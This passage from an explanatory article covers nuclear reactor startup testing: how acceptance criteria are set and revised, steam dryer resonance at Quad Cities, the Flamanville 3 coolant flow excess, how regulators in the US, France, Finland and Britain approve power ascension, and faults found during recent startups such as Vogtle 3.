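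| Average power monitors | Never read below the true power | Agree with the heat balance to within 2 percent of full power |
| Speed of control rod withdrawal | No faster than 3.6 inches a second | Between 2.4 and 3.6 inches a second |
| Oscillations after an upset | Decay ratio below 1 | Decay ratio below 0.25 |

The decay ratio is the size of one swing divided by the size of the previous swing in the same direction. At a ratio of 1, the oscillation never dies out. A ratio of 0.6 meets Level 1 but misses Level 2, and after four more swings in that direction the oscillation has about 13 percent of its original size. At a ratio of 0.25, it has less than half a percent.

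Most of these Level 1 limits restrict errors only in the dangerous direction. They allow a power monitor to read 10 percent too high, for example, because it will then shut the reactor down too early, which is a nuisance but protects the fuel. Most of the Level 2 limits apply in both directions, because an unexpected result either way suggests that a calculation or calibration is wrong.

The weakness of this approach is how it treats a Level 2 miss that nobody can fix. At Clinton, if a reasonable effort failed to correct the miss, engineers could document the result with a full explanation and recommend accepting it, provided the tested system's overall performance was acceptable. This is sensible for a slow valve but harder to defend when the miss suggests a fault in a model, because engineers use the same models for accidents they cannot test. The plant may also already be at higher power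 by the time the investigation ends.

### What follows a missed criterion

When a test fails, the licensee first has to find out why. An instrument may be out of calibration, the crew may have started the test from slightly wrong conditions, or the equipment may be faulty. The prediction may be wrong, in which case the plant could be fine, or the limit itself may have been a mistake. These causes call for different remedies, so a licensee that chooses a remedy before finding the cause is likely to fix the wrong thing.

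The NRC says a missed acceptance criterion may require the licensee to change the plant, have a manufacturer evaluate the gap between the design and the predicted performance, or restrict how the plant operates. Inspectors then check that the right managers have accepted the resolution and that the crew has finished any retests. Because a repair can invalidate an earlier test result, the NRC expects licensees to retest systems that were modified after passing.

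At Clinton, the company wrote down some restrictions in advance. One emergency pump, driven by steam from the reactor, had to deliver at least 600 gallons (about 2,300 litres) a minute within 30 seconds of starting. If the pump missed any of its Level 1 criteria, the plant could run only up to a reduced power, which the company had already plotted on a chart.

The rules for slow control rods were more elaborate. At normal operating pressure, a rod had to reach a certain position within about 1.5 seconds. Up to five rods could take as long as about 2.2 seconds if no two of them were adjacent and the remaining rods were, on average, slightly faster than the ordinary limit. Engineers had worked out how many slow rods the core could tolerate before anyone timed a rod, so the plant could accept a slow one without debating whether to allow it.

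A restriction can also be temporary. Électricité de France (EDF) limited Flamanville 3, a large pressurized-water reactor it built in Normandy, to 80 percent power as a compensating measure while it improved the plant's control of average coolant temperature. In April 2025, EDF asked the French regulator, the ASNR, to let it remove the limit for the reactor's first operating cycle. The regulator agreed 27 days later in *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2025-028804* (2025).

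At Limerick, staff wrote an exception report for each problem with a test, describing what had happened and how they had resolved it. They could resolve an exception without closing it by evaluating it and carrying the remaining work into the next phase. This is practical, since few large projects finish every item on time, but it means that a "resolved" exception can still leave a good deal of work unfinished. For one series of water chemistry tests, the company wrote that all the values were within limits "with three test exceptions", and a few sentences later that the plant had satisfied all the acceptance criteria. The exceptions may well have been trivial, but a manager who read only the later statement would not have learned of them.

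Changing the conditions of a test can have the same effect as changing its limit. Limerick's safety report called for closing all the main steam isolation valves at about 100 percent power. The crew did this on 18 December 1985 at about 92 percent, which made the test somewhat easier. The company told the NRC about the change in a letter of 4 March 1986, a month after the plant entered commercial operation. The gap in testing was probably small, because two weeks after the valve test the crew tripped the turbine at 99 percent power, which also severely tests how the plant copes with a sudden stop in steam flow.

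### Steam dryers and power above the original limit

A startup test programme covers the plant only up to the power at which it ends. Owners of older reactors have often asked to run them at higher power by using margins in the original design. Operators then have to raise power through a range that nobody tested when the plant was new.

The best-known trouble came at Quad Cities, a pair of boiling-water reactors in Illinois. In 2002 the owner, Exelon, raised Unit 2's power to almost 18 percent above its original level. Within months, a plate broke on the steam dryer, a large metal structure at the top of the reactor vessel that removes water droplets from the steam. Exelon fitted a thicker plate, and in 2003 another part of the dryer cracked. The dryer is not a safety system, but loose pieces can travel down the steam pipes and could stop an isolation valve from closing.

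Faster steam pushes harder on everything in its path. The force grows roughly with the square of the speed, so 18 percent more steam means about 39 percent more force. Resonance can add far more. Steam that passes the mouth of a closed side pipe, such as one leading to a relief valve, sheds small whirls at a frequency that rises with the steam's speed. The pipe also has a natural note, like a bottle when someone blows across the top. For a pipe of length L and width d, with steam moving at speed U and sound travelling through it at speed c, the two frequencies are approximately

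whirls: 0.4 × U / d  pipe: c / (4 × L)

In an illustrative case, a side pipe 0.8 metres long and 0.15 metres wide, with sound travelling at 490 metres a second, resonates at about 153 hertz. If the steam moves at 50 metres a second at the original full power, the whirls form at about 133 hertz and the pipe stays fairly quiet. With 18 percent more flow, they form at about 157 hertz. The two frequencies match at an increase of about 15 percent, where the pipe resonates loudly and pressure waves travel back to the dryer. Engineers later traced much of the load at Quad Cities to resonance of this kind. Smooth results at 100 percent of the original power would have given them little warning.

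The NRC approved a 20 percent power increase at Vermont Yankee, another boiling-water reactor, in 2006. The owner, Entergy, raised power in steps of about 5 percent of the original power, and engineers used sensors on the steam pipes to estimate the forces on the dryer. Entergy paused early in the process when readings reached a preset limit, then continued after further analysis and reached the new full power that spring. The steps let engineers look for a rise in vibration while it was still small, which the crew at Quad Cities could not do.

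The NRC drafted separate guidelines for testing large power increases in December 2002 and issued them in August 2006, according to the revision dates in its *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*. Its 2013 guide to startup tests also covers the steam dryer. If the data suggest that the dryer might reach its structural limits, the licensee's procedures must require the crew to lower the power to an acceptable level. Engineers then have to recalculate the loads and show that the dryer can bear them before the crew resumes raising power. Metal under heavy vibration keeps accumulating damage, so the dryer might crack during the review if the crew only held the power steady.

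During the power increase at Quad Cities, there was no adequate measurement of the load on the steam dryer and no limit to compare it with, so the load could not be judged as passing or failing.

### First-of-a-kind tests

New designs raise a similar problem because their equipment has no operating history. The NRC defines first-of-a-kind tests as new, unique or special tests for new design features. It wants applicants to identify these tests while they are applying for approval of the design or the plant.

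The supplier of the ABWR listed 12 such tests before fuel loading and 8 during startup. Several of the startup tests involve familiar upsets, including a turbine trip and the loss of feedwater heating. These tests probably count as new because the plant's response depends on new control systems.

Some new equipment is hard to test by ordinary methods. The NRC's example is a type of valve in newer reactors' safety systems that opens when a small explosive charge fires. Firing a charge uses it up, so the NRC asks for checks of the firing circuit and tests on a sample of charges. The acceptance criterion then applies to the sample, and engineers have to argue that the installed charges are the same as the ones tested.

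If a reactor design differs greatly from earlier ones, its supplier can prove the safety features by analysis, experiments, experience or a mixture of these. The supplier can also test a prototype plant, which may sell electricity. The NRC may impose extra requirements on the prototype's site, safety equipment or operation to protect people while the features are unproven.

A missed criterion is hardest to interpret at the first plant of a design. If the twentieth reactor of a type gives an odd reading, its engineers can compare it with the other nineteen. At the first, they cannot tell from the reading alone whether the plant has a fault or every plant of the design will behave the same way. The prediction also depends more on computer models and small-scale experiments, so it is more likely to be wrong. Licensees will sometimes need to revise criteria for new designs, when they have the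 least experience to guide them.

### The maximum flow at Flamanville

Flamanville 3 missed an acceptance criterion on 27 December 2025, when the crew first measured the flow in its coolant loops at full power. Four pumps push water through the core and around four loops, where the water gives up its heat to make steam. The limit for each loop was 30,595 cubic metres an hour. Loop 2 exceeded it by 93 cubic metres an hour, or about 0.3 percent, and loop 4 by 8, or about 0.03 percent. The flow through the reactor vessel met its own criteria.

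Too little flow is the more obvious danger, since the water cools the core, but too much can also cause harm. Faster water puts more force on the equipment. In an accident such as a broken steam pipe, the loop water cools sharply. Colder water strengthens the chain reaction, and a faster flow brings it to the core sooner.

EDF asked to raise the limit by 500 cubic metres an hour, or 1.6 percent, for all four loops. The higher limit would apply during the first operating cycle, until the crew repeated the test at full power at the start of the second. EDF submitted evidence that the equipment could withstand the higher flow and that its safety case would still hold, including if a steam pipe or a feedwater pipe broke.

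The regulator's safety experts gave their view on 23 January 2026 in ASNR's *Avis d'expertise n° 2026-00007* (2026). They had no comments on EDF's evidence, judged the effect of the change to be very small, and found it acceptable. This was advice to the part of the regulator that handles the request, not an authorisation.

The experts did object that the plant's operating rules did not say what the operators should do if the flow was too high. When the rules give no instruction, EDF has 30 days to bring the plant back into compliance, and the experts called this unacceptable for a criterion that concerns cooling. They asked to discuss the issue at the first review of how the rules have worked in practice. If the 30 days ran from the day of the test, they would have ended on 26 January, three days after the opinion. The excess at Flamanville was tiny, but the same 30 days would have applied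 to a much larger one.

### When changing a criterion is sound

A licensee with a finished reactor has strong reasons to prefer revising a test limit to modifying equipment such as a pump. But a revision can be honest, because engineers set limits before they have seen the plant run, sometimes more cautiously than the accident calculations require. If licensees could never revise a limit, they would have to modify sound equipment.

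A change to a test limit is easiest to defend when engineers can trace the old limit to its source and say which step in its derivation has changed. If the limit came from an accident calculation, they can repeat the calculation with the new value and see whether the plant still meets the final safety requirement, such as a maximum fuel temperature. That requirement should stay fixed, because the test no longer constrains anything if both can change.

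EDF's request meets this standard fairly well, because it was based on the consequences of a higher flow in specific accidents. The increase of 500 is more than five times the largest excess, but a large allowance is reasonable if the analysis covers all of it, and EDF's analysis assumed the full increase. A limit of 30,700, set just above the measurement, would have been worse in one respect, because it would have been derived from the result. Ordinary scatter in the next measurement might also have exceeded it.

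The case is weaker on the cause of the extra flow. The experts' opinion covers what the extra flow could do but not why two loops exceeded the limit. If the pumps are slightly stronger than EDF expected, a new limit is probably the right answer. If the flow measurement is biased, the true flow may be different from what anyone thinks, and a higher limit would leave the bias in place. EDF had also already decided to relax the criterion permanently before the reactor restarted for its second cycle. The end date on the temporary change was therefore a deadline for more paperwork, not for a return to the old limit.

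Another check is whether the licensee would have accepted the same argument before the test. Clinton's allowance for five slow rods passes this check because the company wrote it down in advance. An argument made only after a failure deserves more scrutiny, particularly if it would also have excused a failure twice as large. NRC inspectors check that changes to a test don't alter its basic objectives and that the licensee has recorded the reason for each change.

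Small relaxations can also add up. Suppose that a calculation leaves a 3 percent margin, and three teams each show that their own 1.5 percent change fits within it. Each analysis is correct by itself, but together the changes exceed the margin by half. To catch this, someone has to keep a single record of the margin already used, and each new request has to start from that record instead of the original design.

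## Who decides that a reactor may go to the next power level

Broadly speaking, the regulator approves each step of a reactor's startup in France, Finland and Canada. When EDF wanted to take Flamanville 3 above 80 percent power in December 2025, it had to write to the French regulator and wait for a signed decision. In the United States, the regulator makes its main decision before the reactor first runs, and the company lifts most of the later holds. When Limerick's crew finished the tests at one power level in September 1985, the company's own staff judged the results, and the next tests began a day later.

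### Holds that the company lifts itself

In Regulatory Guide 1.68, the NRC asks the licensee to choose who will approve the test results at about 25, 50 and 75 percent power. The NRC does not reserve a decision for itself at any of these levels. It asks for the approved test procedures about 60 days before the crew uses them, so that inspectors have time to choose which tests to watch. It also expects a startup report that compares the results with the criteria and justifies accepting any equipment that did not perform as predicted.

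Because the guide is not binding, NRC staff may not tell a company that ignoring it is a violation unless the guide is part of the plant's licensing basis, the documents and commitments on which the licence rests. In practice, the company describes its test programme in its safety report, and the NRC inspects the plant against that description.

Inspectors read procedures, witness some tests and check a sample of the results. If they find a serious problem, the NRC can order the company to reduce power or shut down. Otherwise the company continues, so the burden is on inspectors to find a reason to stop.

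There is a decent case for letting the licensee decide, since it knows the plant best and is legally responsible for its safety, and a regulator that signs off every step might weaken that responsibility. But the people who lift the hold work for a company that loses money while it waits. A company could choose reviewers who don't answer to the managers in charge of the schedule, but the NRC's advice on hold points does not ask for this. The guide also adds some pressure by telling companies to finish the power ascension in an "orderly and expeditious manner" and warning that a long delay may indicate poor management or a basic design problem.

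### Low-power licences, Shoreham and Seabrook

The NRC used to control the step above 5 percent of rated power directly. Under the older licensing route, Part 50 of its regulations, a company first obtained a construction permit, then applied for an operating licence when construction was well advanced. The NRC often licensed operation in two stages. A low-power licence allowed the company to load fuel and test the reactor at up to 5 percent, and the commissioners voted separately on full power. If opponents had obtained a hearing on the operating licence, the company could ask to begin low-power testing before the hearing ended.

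Emergency planning caused a long dispute at Shoreham, a plant on Long Island about 60 miles east of Manhattan. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that a safe evacuation after an accident was impossible, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. New York State backed the county. The NRC nevertheless let the owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, load fuel in December 1984 and run the reactor at up to 5 percent of full power from July 1985.

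The opponents objected that low-power testing would contaminate a clean plant that might never be allowed to operate. Used fuel needs guarding and disposal, whereas unused fuel can be sold, and a radioactive plant costs much more to dismantle than a clean one. They also feared that officials might find it harder to refuse a licence to a reactor that was already working. The NRC answered that low-power testing could uncover faults early and did not commit the agency to granting a full-power licence. A federal appeals court refused to halt the tests in 1985.

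Shoreham produced about as much energy in its lifetime as it would have in two days at full power. The NRC granted the full-power licence in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed to hand the plant to the state for closure. The plant had cost more than $5 billion, and dismantling it cost a little under $200 million.

A similar argument delayed Seabrook, which stands about two miles from the Massachusetts border. In 1986 Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts refused to submit evacuation plans for the towns on his side of the border. The NRC changed its rules the next year so that it could judge a plan written by the company instead. The plant's main owner went bankrupt in January 1988, and the NRC then required the owners to show that they could pay to decommission the plant if they tested it at low power and never received a full-power licence. This addressed one part of the sunk-cost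 objection by making the owners set money aside in case the licence was refused.

Seabrook received its low-power licence in May 1989. During the natural circulation test that June, the water level in one vessel fell below the point at which the procedure required operators to shut the reactor down by hand, but they let the test continue for several minutes. The NRC then imposed an unplanned hold, keeping the plant shut down until it was satisfied with the company's response. It granted the full-power licence in March 1990.

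Shoreham and Seabrook don't settle whether early stages create momentum. Shoreham closed despite passing its low-power tests, and Seabrook might have won its licence without them. At both plants, most of the money had already gone into construction, and the low-power stage added at most a few percent to the cost. The opponents had a stronger argument that measurements at 5 percent power could not help resolve the dispute, which was about evacuation. Almost nobody disputed that the reactors would work. Passing a test on one question can easily look like progress on another, so it makes sense to settle any question that could stop the whole project before starting a stage that cannot help answer it.

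### One finding before fuel, then written notices

In 1989 the NRC adopted a new licensing route, Part 52, largely to move such disputes earlier. A company can apply for a combined licence to build and operate a plant, so opponents can contest the site, the design and the emergency plans before construction. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must complete, with their acceptance criteria. Under section 52.103(g) of the regulations, the company may not operate the reactor until the NRC finds that it has met those criteria.

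The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia were the first to go through this process. Southern Nuclear, which operates them for their owner, received the licences in February 2012. The NRC made its finding for Unit 3 more than ten years later and announced on 3 August 2022 that Southern Nuclear could load fuel and begin operation (NRC 2022). Andrea Veil, who directed the NRC's reactor office, said the agency had independently verified that the company had built the unit properly.

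This finding could not cover the tests that need a running reactor, so the NRC wrote licence conditions requiring Southern Nuclear to notify the agency when each group of those tests had succeeded. An NRC plan sent to colleagues in *SNC Notification Received of Vogtle Unit 4* (Gleaves, 2024) gives the dates for Unit 3.

| Tests that the company reported complete | Date of notice | What it could do next |
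|---|---|---|
| Tests before criticality | 2 March 2023 | Make the reactor critical and run it at up to 5 percent |
| First criticality and low-power tests | 7 March 2023 | Carry out power ascension tests up to full power |
| Power ascension tests | 29 July 2023 | Run steadily at up to 100 percent |

The company needed only the notice of 7 March to take the reactor from 5 percent to full power. The NRC made no formal decision at 25, 50 or 75 percent.

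The notices took effect without a reply. At Unit 4, Southern Nuclear reported the end of the power ascension tests on the evening of Friday 26 April 2024. Gleaves told his colleagues on Sunday morning, more than a day after the company gained permission to run steadily at full power. In its letter, the company stated in one sentence that it had completed the tests successfully, and it included no results.

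Besides the letter, the NRC had information from its resident inspectors, who work at the plant full time and had followed the testing. American law also requires a licensee's statements to the NRC to be complete and accurate, and a company that sent a false notice would risk its licence and possibly criminal charges. These protections work well against dishonesty but less well when a company sincerely misreads a result, because nobody outside the company has to agree with its reading before the power goes up.

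Part 52 also has the NRC settle most questions earlier, when it has less evidence about the finished plant but a refusal costs the owner less. Under the older process, the NRC decided about full power after the plant had been built and had passed its low-power tests, but by then the owner had spent billions.

### Formal approvals in France and Finland

In May 2024 the French regulator, then called the ASN, authorised EDF to put Flamanville 3 into service, subject to further approvals. The ASN merged with its technical advisers in January 2025 to become the ASNR. According to ASN's *Principales étapes suivant la mise en service du réacteur EPR de Flamanville*, EDF first had to send a file on the reactor's main coolant and steam circuits before heating them to 110°C, the temperature at which they legally entered service. It then needed the regulator's agreement before first criticality, before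 going above 25 percent of rated power, and before going above 80 percent.

The hold at 25 percent was mainly to check the calibration of the system that shuts the reactor down automatically. By 80 percent, EDF would have done most of its tests, and the regulator could compare the results with the safety analysis. Each hold therefore came at a level where a particular question could be answered, which is a better reason for choosing a level than even spacing.

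| Step | EDF's request | Decision | Evidence that the regulator cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| First criticality | 30 August 2024 | 2 September 2024 | Report of EDF's internal commission on test results; file on the main circuits; sample checks during fuel loading and pre-critical tests |
| Above 25 percent | 28 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | Results up to 25 percent; sample checks since criticality |
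| Above 80 percent | 2 December 2025, with additions up to 11 December | 12 December 2025 | EDF's file; sample checks between 25 and 80 percent |

ASN's *Décision no CODEP-CAE-047644* (2024), the first approval, shows that the French system includes the American one. An internal EDF commission had to judge the results acceptable before EDF asked to start the reactor, so the company still lifted its own hold. The regulator then added a second hold.

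ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025) describes the step above 25 percent power in more detail than the decision itself. EDF had to show that the core monitoring and protection system was available and that the physics test results agreed with the design. The regulator also examined the significant events EDF had reported and the corrections it had made. The notice gives 21 January as the date of EDF's request, with additions on the 29th, but ASNR's *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2025-006997* (2025) refers to a letter of the 28th, so the regulator took between three and ten days to decide.

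In each decision, the regulator states that EDF's evidence is satisfactory and that its own sample checks found nothing to cast doubt on the reactor's fitness to continue. It does not say which results it found most persuasive or how close any of them came to a limit. The staff who advised the deputy director general, who signed the decisions, presumably knew much more, but an outsider would learn little from the text about how demanding the review was.

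EDF has two months to challenge any of the decisions before France's highest administrative court, and could challenge a refusal in the same way, so the regulator has to be ready to defend its reasons. Under ASNR's *Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025), the 80 percent limit excludes normal fluctuations caused by tests at that level.

There was no formal hold above 80 percent power. The excess coolant flow was found on 27 December 2025, 15 days after the final approval. The reactor had already reached full power, so the regulator had to consider the excess flow as a request to change a limit.

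Finland has more steps at low power. Olkiluoto 3 has the same general design as Flamanville 3. In December 2021 the regulator, STUK, gave the utility TVO permission to make the reactor critical and run low-power tests. World Nuclear News' *TVO cleared to start up OL3 reactor* reported that TVO would need further permits at 5, 30 and 60 percent power, and that STUK would watch the most important tests at the plant and check the results.

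STUK also separated the permission from the final check. It had reviewed the earlier tests, including those that TVO repeated after modifying some systems, but its decision listed open issues. Its staff still had to go to the plant and confirm that TVO had dealt with them before the reactor became critical. This lets a regulator grant permission while small items are unfinished and still keep track of them.

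The IAEA also sent a review mission to the plant in March 2018, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, carried out a pre-startup review in 2019 and returned in 2020. Neither organisation could stop TVO from going ahead, but their findings gave STUK and TVO another source of evidence.

In its *Finnish report on nuclear safety* (2022), the regulator STUK describes a strategy that ties oversight more closely to risk and puts more emphasis on the operators' responsibility. The report also mentions a general overhaul of nuclear safety law, so a future Finnish reactor may face a different set of permits.

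### British consents and the international standards

In Britain, the regulator chooses which stages of commissioning need its consent. Licence Condition 21, one of the standard conditions that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches to every nuclear site licence, requires the licensee to make arrangements for commissioning and to divide the work into stages where appropriate. If the ONR specifies a stage, the licensee may not start it without the ONR's consent. The licensee must also appoint qualified people to control and witness the tests and assess the results.

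This flexibility is attractive because the ONR can require its consent for a new design at an early stage and leave routine steps to the company. It also makes the system hard for outsiders to judge, because they cannot tell from the condition alone how many holds a particular plant will have. Britain's most recent power reactor, Sizewell B, started in 1995, and the next two, at Hinkley Point C, are still under construction.

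Under the IAEA's safety standards, the operator and the regulator should both accept the results of the necessary tests before first criticality and the first rise in power. The NRC considers its Regulatory Guide 1.68 consistent with the basic principles of the IAEA's 2003 commissioning guide, which the IAEA replaced in 2014. Under the American guide, however, only the company has to approve results at each hold.

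Both things can be true if a regulator may accept results in advance, by agreeing to a test programme and the conditions for moving on. The Vogtle licences seem to work this way. This is a loose reading of "accept", though, because the NRC agreed to the conditions before there were any results. The French and Finnish approvals fit the standard more naturally.

### Reactors that the Department of Energy authorises

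In May 2025, the US president ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations (Executive Order 14300). In a related order, he told the Department of Energy to bring at least three advanced reactors to criticality by 4 July 2026. Four reached it by that date, Patel (2026) reported in *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*. The Department of Energy (2026) described the fourth, Aalo-X, as having completed a zero-power demonstration, so its operators had not yet tested the plant with significant heat from the reactor.

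The department authorises these reactors itself, without an NRC licence. POWER Magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) describes the steps for one of them, a gas-cooled reactor in Utah. The department approved a preliminary safety analysis in February 2026 and the final one on 23 April, and a readiness review followed. The reactor was critical by 18 June, eight weeks after the final approval, and the owner said it had begun to raise power.

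Ward 250 will start with tests at 100 kilowatts of heat, about 1/34,000 of the power of a Vogtle reactor, so an accident there could release far less radioactive material. A light process is reasonable at that size. However, the department had to judge whether reactors were ready while under orders to start three of them by a set date. A reviewer with a deadline may still be careful, but outsiders have less reason to assume so. Congress created the NRC in 1974 partly because the Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

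Evidence from these reactors can now count towards a commercial licence. When the NRC proposed this in April 2026, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said developers should not have to "start over from scratch" if another agency had done most of the work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026). Twelve NRC staff were already working with the department on its pilot projects.

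The NRC issued the final rule later in 2026. An applicant may cite an authorisation by the Department of Energy or the Department of War as evidence that its design's safety features work. The applicant must show how the authorisation satisfies each NRC requirement and explain any change in the design, the hazards, the site or the assumptions behind the safety analysis. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* called the rule the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the executive order.

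The rule drew 136 separate comments. Critics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that opponents mainly feared that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because military data might be classified, and that the Departments of Energy and Defense might accept more risk than the NRC does. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and added a passage to the rule confirming that its safety standards had not changed.

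Whether that reply is enough will depend on how the NRC handles differences between the tested reactor and the commercial one. Bringing a reactor to criticality tests little of its cooling equipment, and a run at 100 kilowatts gives limited evidence about a plant meant to produce several megawatts of electricity. The rule requires applicants to account for such differences, but an overworked reviewer might still give a government authorisation more weight than the test behind it deserves.

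### Other changes to American licensing

The NRC is also creating new routes to a licence. In March 2026 it completed Part 53, which covers many kinds of advanced reactors. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would add a faster process for microreactors, which are small enough to build in a factory. Acharya (2026) reported in *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* that the agency could issue a licence through this process within six months to a year. Some developers want to load fuel and test each unit at the factory before delivery, so they might carry out the low-power stage hundreds of miles from where the reactor will run.

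The NRC published the broadest proposal in July 2026 and called it the most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades (NRC, 2026). Comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and Nieh expected the final version to reach the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The NRC's summary of the major provisions includes no change to power hold points.

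One provision could affect the holds indirectly. A company often needs the NRC's approval to replace a calculation method used in its safety analysis. POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that companies could make some of these changes without asking if the NRC had approved their programme for checking computer models. This could be an improvement, because the present rules discourage companies from adopting better tools. But a startup test is only as strict as the prediction it checks. If a company can revise its model, derive the test criterion from it and then lift the hold, the NRC will depend heavily on having approved the right checking programme.

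New hearing rules would also shorten any future dispute like Shoreham's. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reported that the NRC published them on 3 November 2026 and that they apply to cases announced from 3 December. Most contested applications for an operating licence will follow a schedule of about 18 months. The schedules do not apply to hearings about initial operation under a combined licence, where the NRC decides whether a plant like Vogtle has met its criteria.

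Later in November, the NRC issued voluntary guidance for applicants who want to use earlier government authorisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The article also reported that the NRC had narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviews reactor safety independently of the agency's staff.

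The NRC is losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were the most senior and experienced, and the White House's budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. A shortage of inspectors matters more in the American system than it might appear, because a company can keep raising power without the NRC's involvement. In France, a shortage of reviewers would delay the decision, and the company would complain.

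### What happens if nobody acts

| Arrangement | Who decides | Evidence | If nobody acts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guide's hold points | Group chosen by the company | Test results and acceptance criteria | Power stays where it is, under the company's own procedure | One day between review and further tests in a case at Limerick |
| Vogtle notices | Company, by writing to the NRC | Statement that tests succeeded; inspections | Power may rise once the NRC has the notice | None for a reply |
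| French approvals | ASNR | Company's file; sample checks | Reactor may not pass the limit | Three to ten days after the request |
| Finnish permits | STUK | Test results; checks at the plant | Reactor may not pass the limit | Depends on STUK's review |
| British consents | ONR, for stages it specifies | Company's safety documents and test reports | The stage may not begin | Depends on the ONR's review |
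| Older US low-power licence | NRC commissioners, for full power | Tests, inspections, hearings and emergency plans | Reactor stays at 5 percent or below | Over nine months at Seabrook, almost four years at Shoreham |
| Department of Energy pilot programme | Department of Energy | Safety analysis and readiness review | Reactor may not start | Eight weeks from final approval to criticality at Ward 250 |

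The length of a delay doesn't show how thorough the review was. At Shoreham, the commissioners were waiting on a dispute about evacuation. At Flamanville, the delays were short, but the regulator had been inspecting the plant for months before EDF made each request.

Flamanville 3 gives some idea of what a regulator's approval costs. The reactor can produce about 1,630 megawatts of electricity, so waiting at 80 percent power for all ten days in December 2025 would have lost about 78,000 megawatt-hours, worth roughly €5 million at €60 per megawatt-hour. The real cost was probably lower, because EDF could use some of that time for other work. Even €5 million is a tiny share of the plant's cost, which EDF had estimated at more than €13 billion. EDF needed over ten months to get from one approval to the next, and the regulator's review of the second request took ten days of that.

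An approval like the French one is therefore a small burden if the regulator can answer in days. If it takes months, the company will push for exemptions, or politicians will replace the approval with something faster. A notice that takes effect automatically avoids this problem, but the company can't tell from the lack of a reply whether the regulator reviewed the results.

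## What startup testing has caught and what it has missed

A hold point delays startup, which is worthwhile only if its tests find faults that matter. Five reactors that started up in Finland, France and the United States between 2016 and 2025 provide a recent record of what testing finds. The most important misses, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, are older. At Chernobyl, the test itself led to the accident.

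### Vogtle 3, from first criticality to commercial service

Georgia Power, the largest owner of the Vogtle plant, had to report to the state's utility regulator every six months, so outsiders can follow the startup of Unit 3 closely. The company's *Twenty-ninth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023) gives the main dates and the power levels at which crews tested the reactor: 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent.

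| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Parent company discloses vibration in cooling system pipes |
| 6 March | First criticality |
| 1 April | First electricity to the grid |
| 2 May | Operators shut down the turbine from 75 percent power, then the reactor |
| 29 May | First full power |
| 16 June | Georgia Power discloses a degraded seal in the generator |
| 9 July | Reactor shuts down automatically at 45 percent |
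| 31 July | Commercial service |

The pipe vibration was probably the most important of these faults for safety. Staff found it during planned tests before first criticality, and it delayed the expected service date from the first quarter to April, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 projected to enter service in April* (2023). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the builders had apparently never installed some of the braces in the design. Steven Roetger, who monitored the project for the state regulator's staff, said that these pipes would flood the containment if the reactor could not reach a safe shutdown. William Jacobs, another monitor, said that problems normally surface in startup testing but that missing braces were "rather unusual". Because the fault was a departure from the design, an inspector could have found it earlier and more cheaply by checking the pipes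 against a drawing.

The shutdown on 2 May began in the turbine hall, when water rose too high in some of the heaters that warm the water returning to the steam generators. Three strings of heaters cut out automatically. After operators tripped the turbine, the strainers at the inlets of all three main feedwater pumps showed a high pressure difference, usually a sign of clogging. Southern Nuclear (2023) told the NRC that operators scrammed the reactor at 14 percent power because it was about to lose its main water supply.

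A problem with the seal that keeps cooling hydrogen inside the generator delayed service from June to July. S&P Global (2023) reported that power ascension testing was already about 95 percent complete.

On 9 July 2023, the voltage supplying the coolant pumps fell during testing. The pumps slowed, and the protection system shut the reactor down because of low flow, according to NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 09, 2023* (2023). Southern Nuclear's *Licensee Event Report 2023-005-00* (2023), which appears to concern the same shutdown, attributes it to inadequate turbine trip logic, the rules the control system uses to stop the turbine. Mistakes like this, in which a fault in the turbine's controls shuts down the reactor, justify testing the whole plant together.

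The tests that deliberately disrupted the plant went better. NRC inspectors recorded that crews cut off outside power at the 25 and 50 percent plateaus and tripped the plant from full power. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the unit also passed its load rejection test. Roetger nevertheless testified that startup problems, many of them avoidable, had caused several shutdowns and months of delay. By 31 July, the unit had produced a little over 800,000 megawatt-hours, about a quarter of what it could have produced at full power since it joined the grid.

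### Faults at the other four reactors

| Reactor and fault | Stage | How it came to light | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3: pipe vibration | Before fuel loading | Planned hot test | Unclear; led to changes at all reactors of the design |
| Olkiluoto 3: loose material in the turbine's steam reheater | Testing allowed up to 60 percent | Found during a stop in testing | Three months |
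| Olkiluoto 3: cracked feedwater pumps | Weeks after first full power | Maintenance inspection | About four months, including a later valve fault |
| Vogtle 4: coolant pump motor | After fuel loading, before criticality | Motor failed during the test phase | About 85 days to replace the pump |
| Flamanville 3: cooling system and turbine bearings | Soon after approval to exceed 25 percent | Shutdown for checks and maintenance | About two months offline |
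| Watts Bar 2: transformer fire | Near the end of power ascension | The fire itself | About four weeks |

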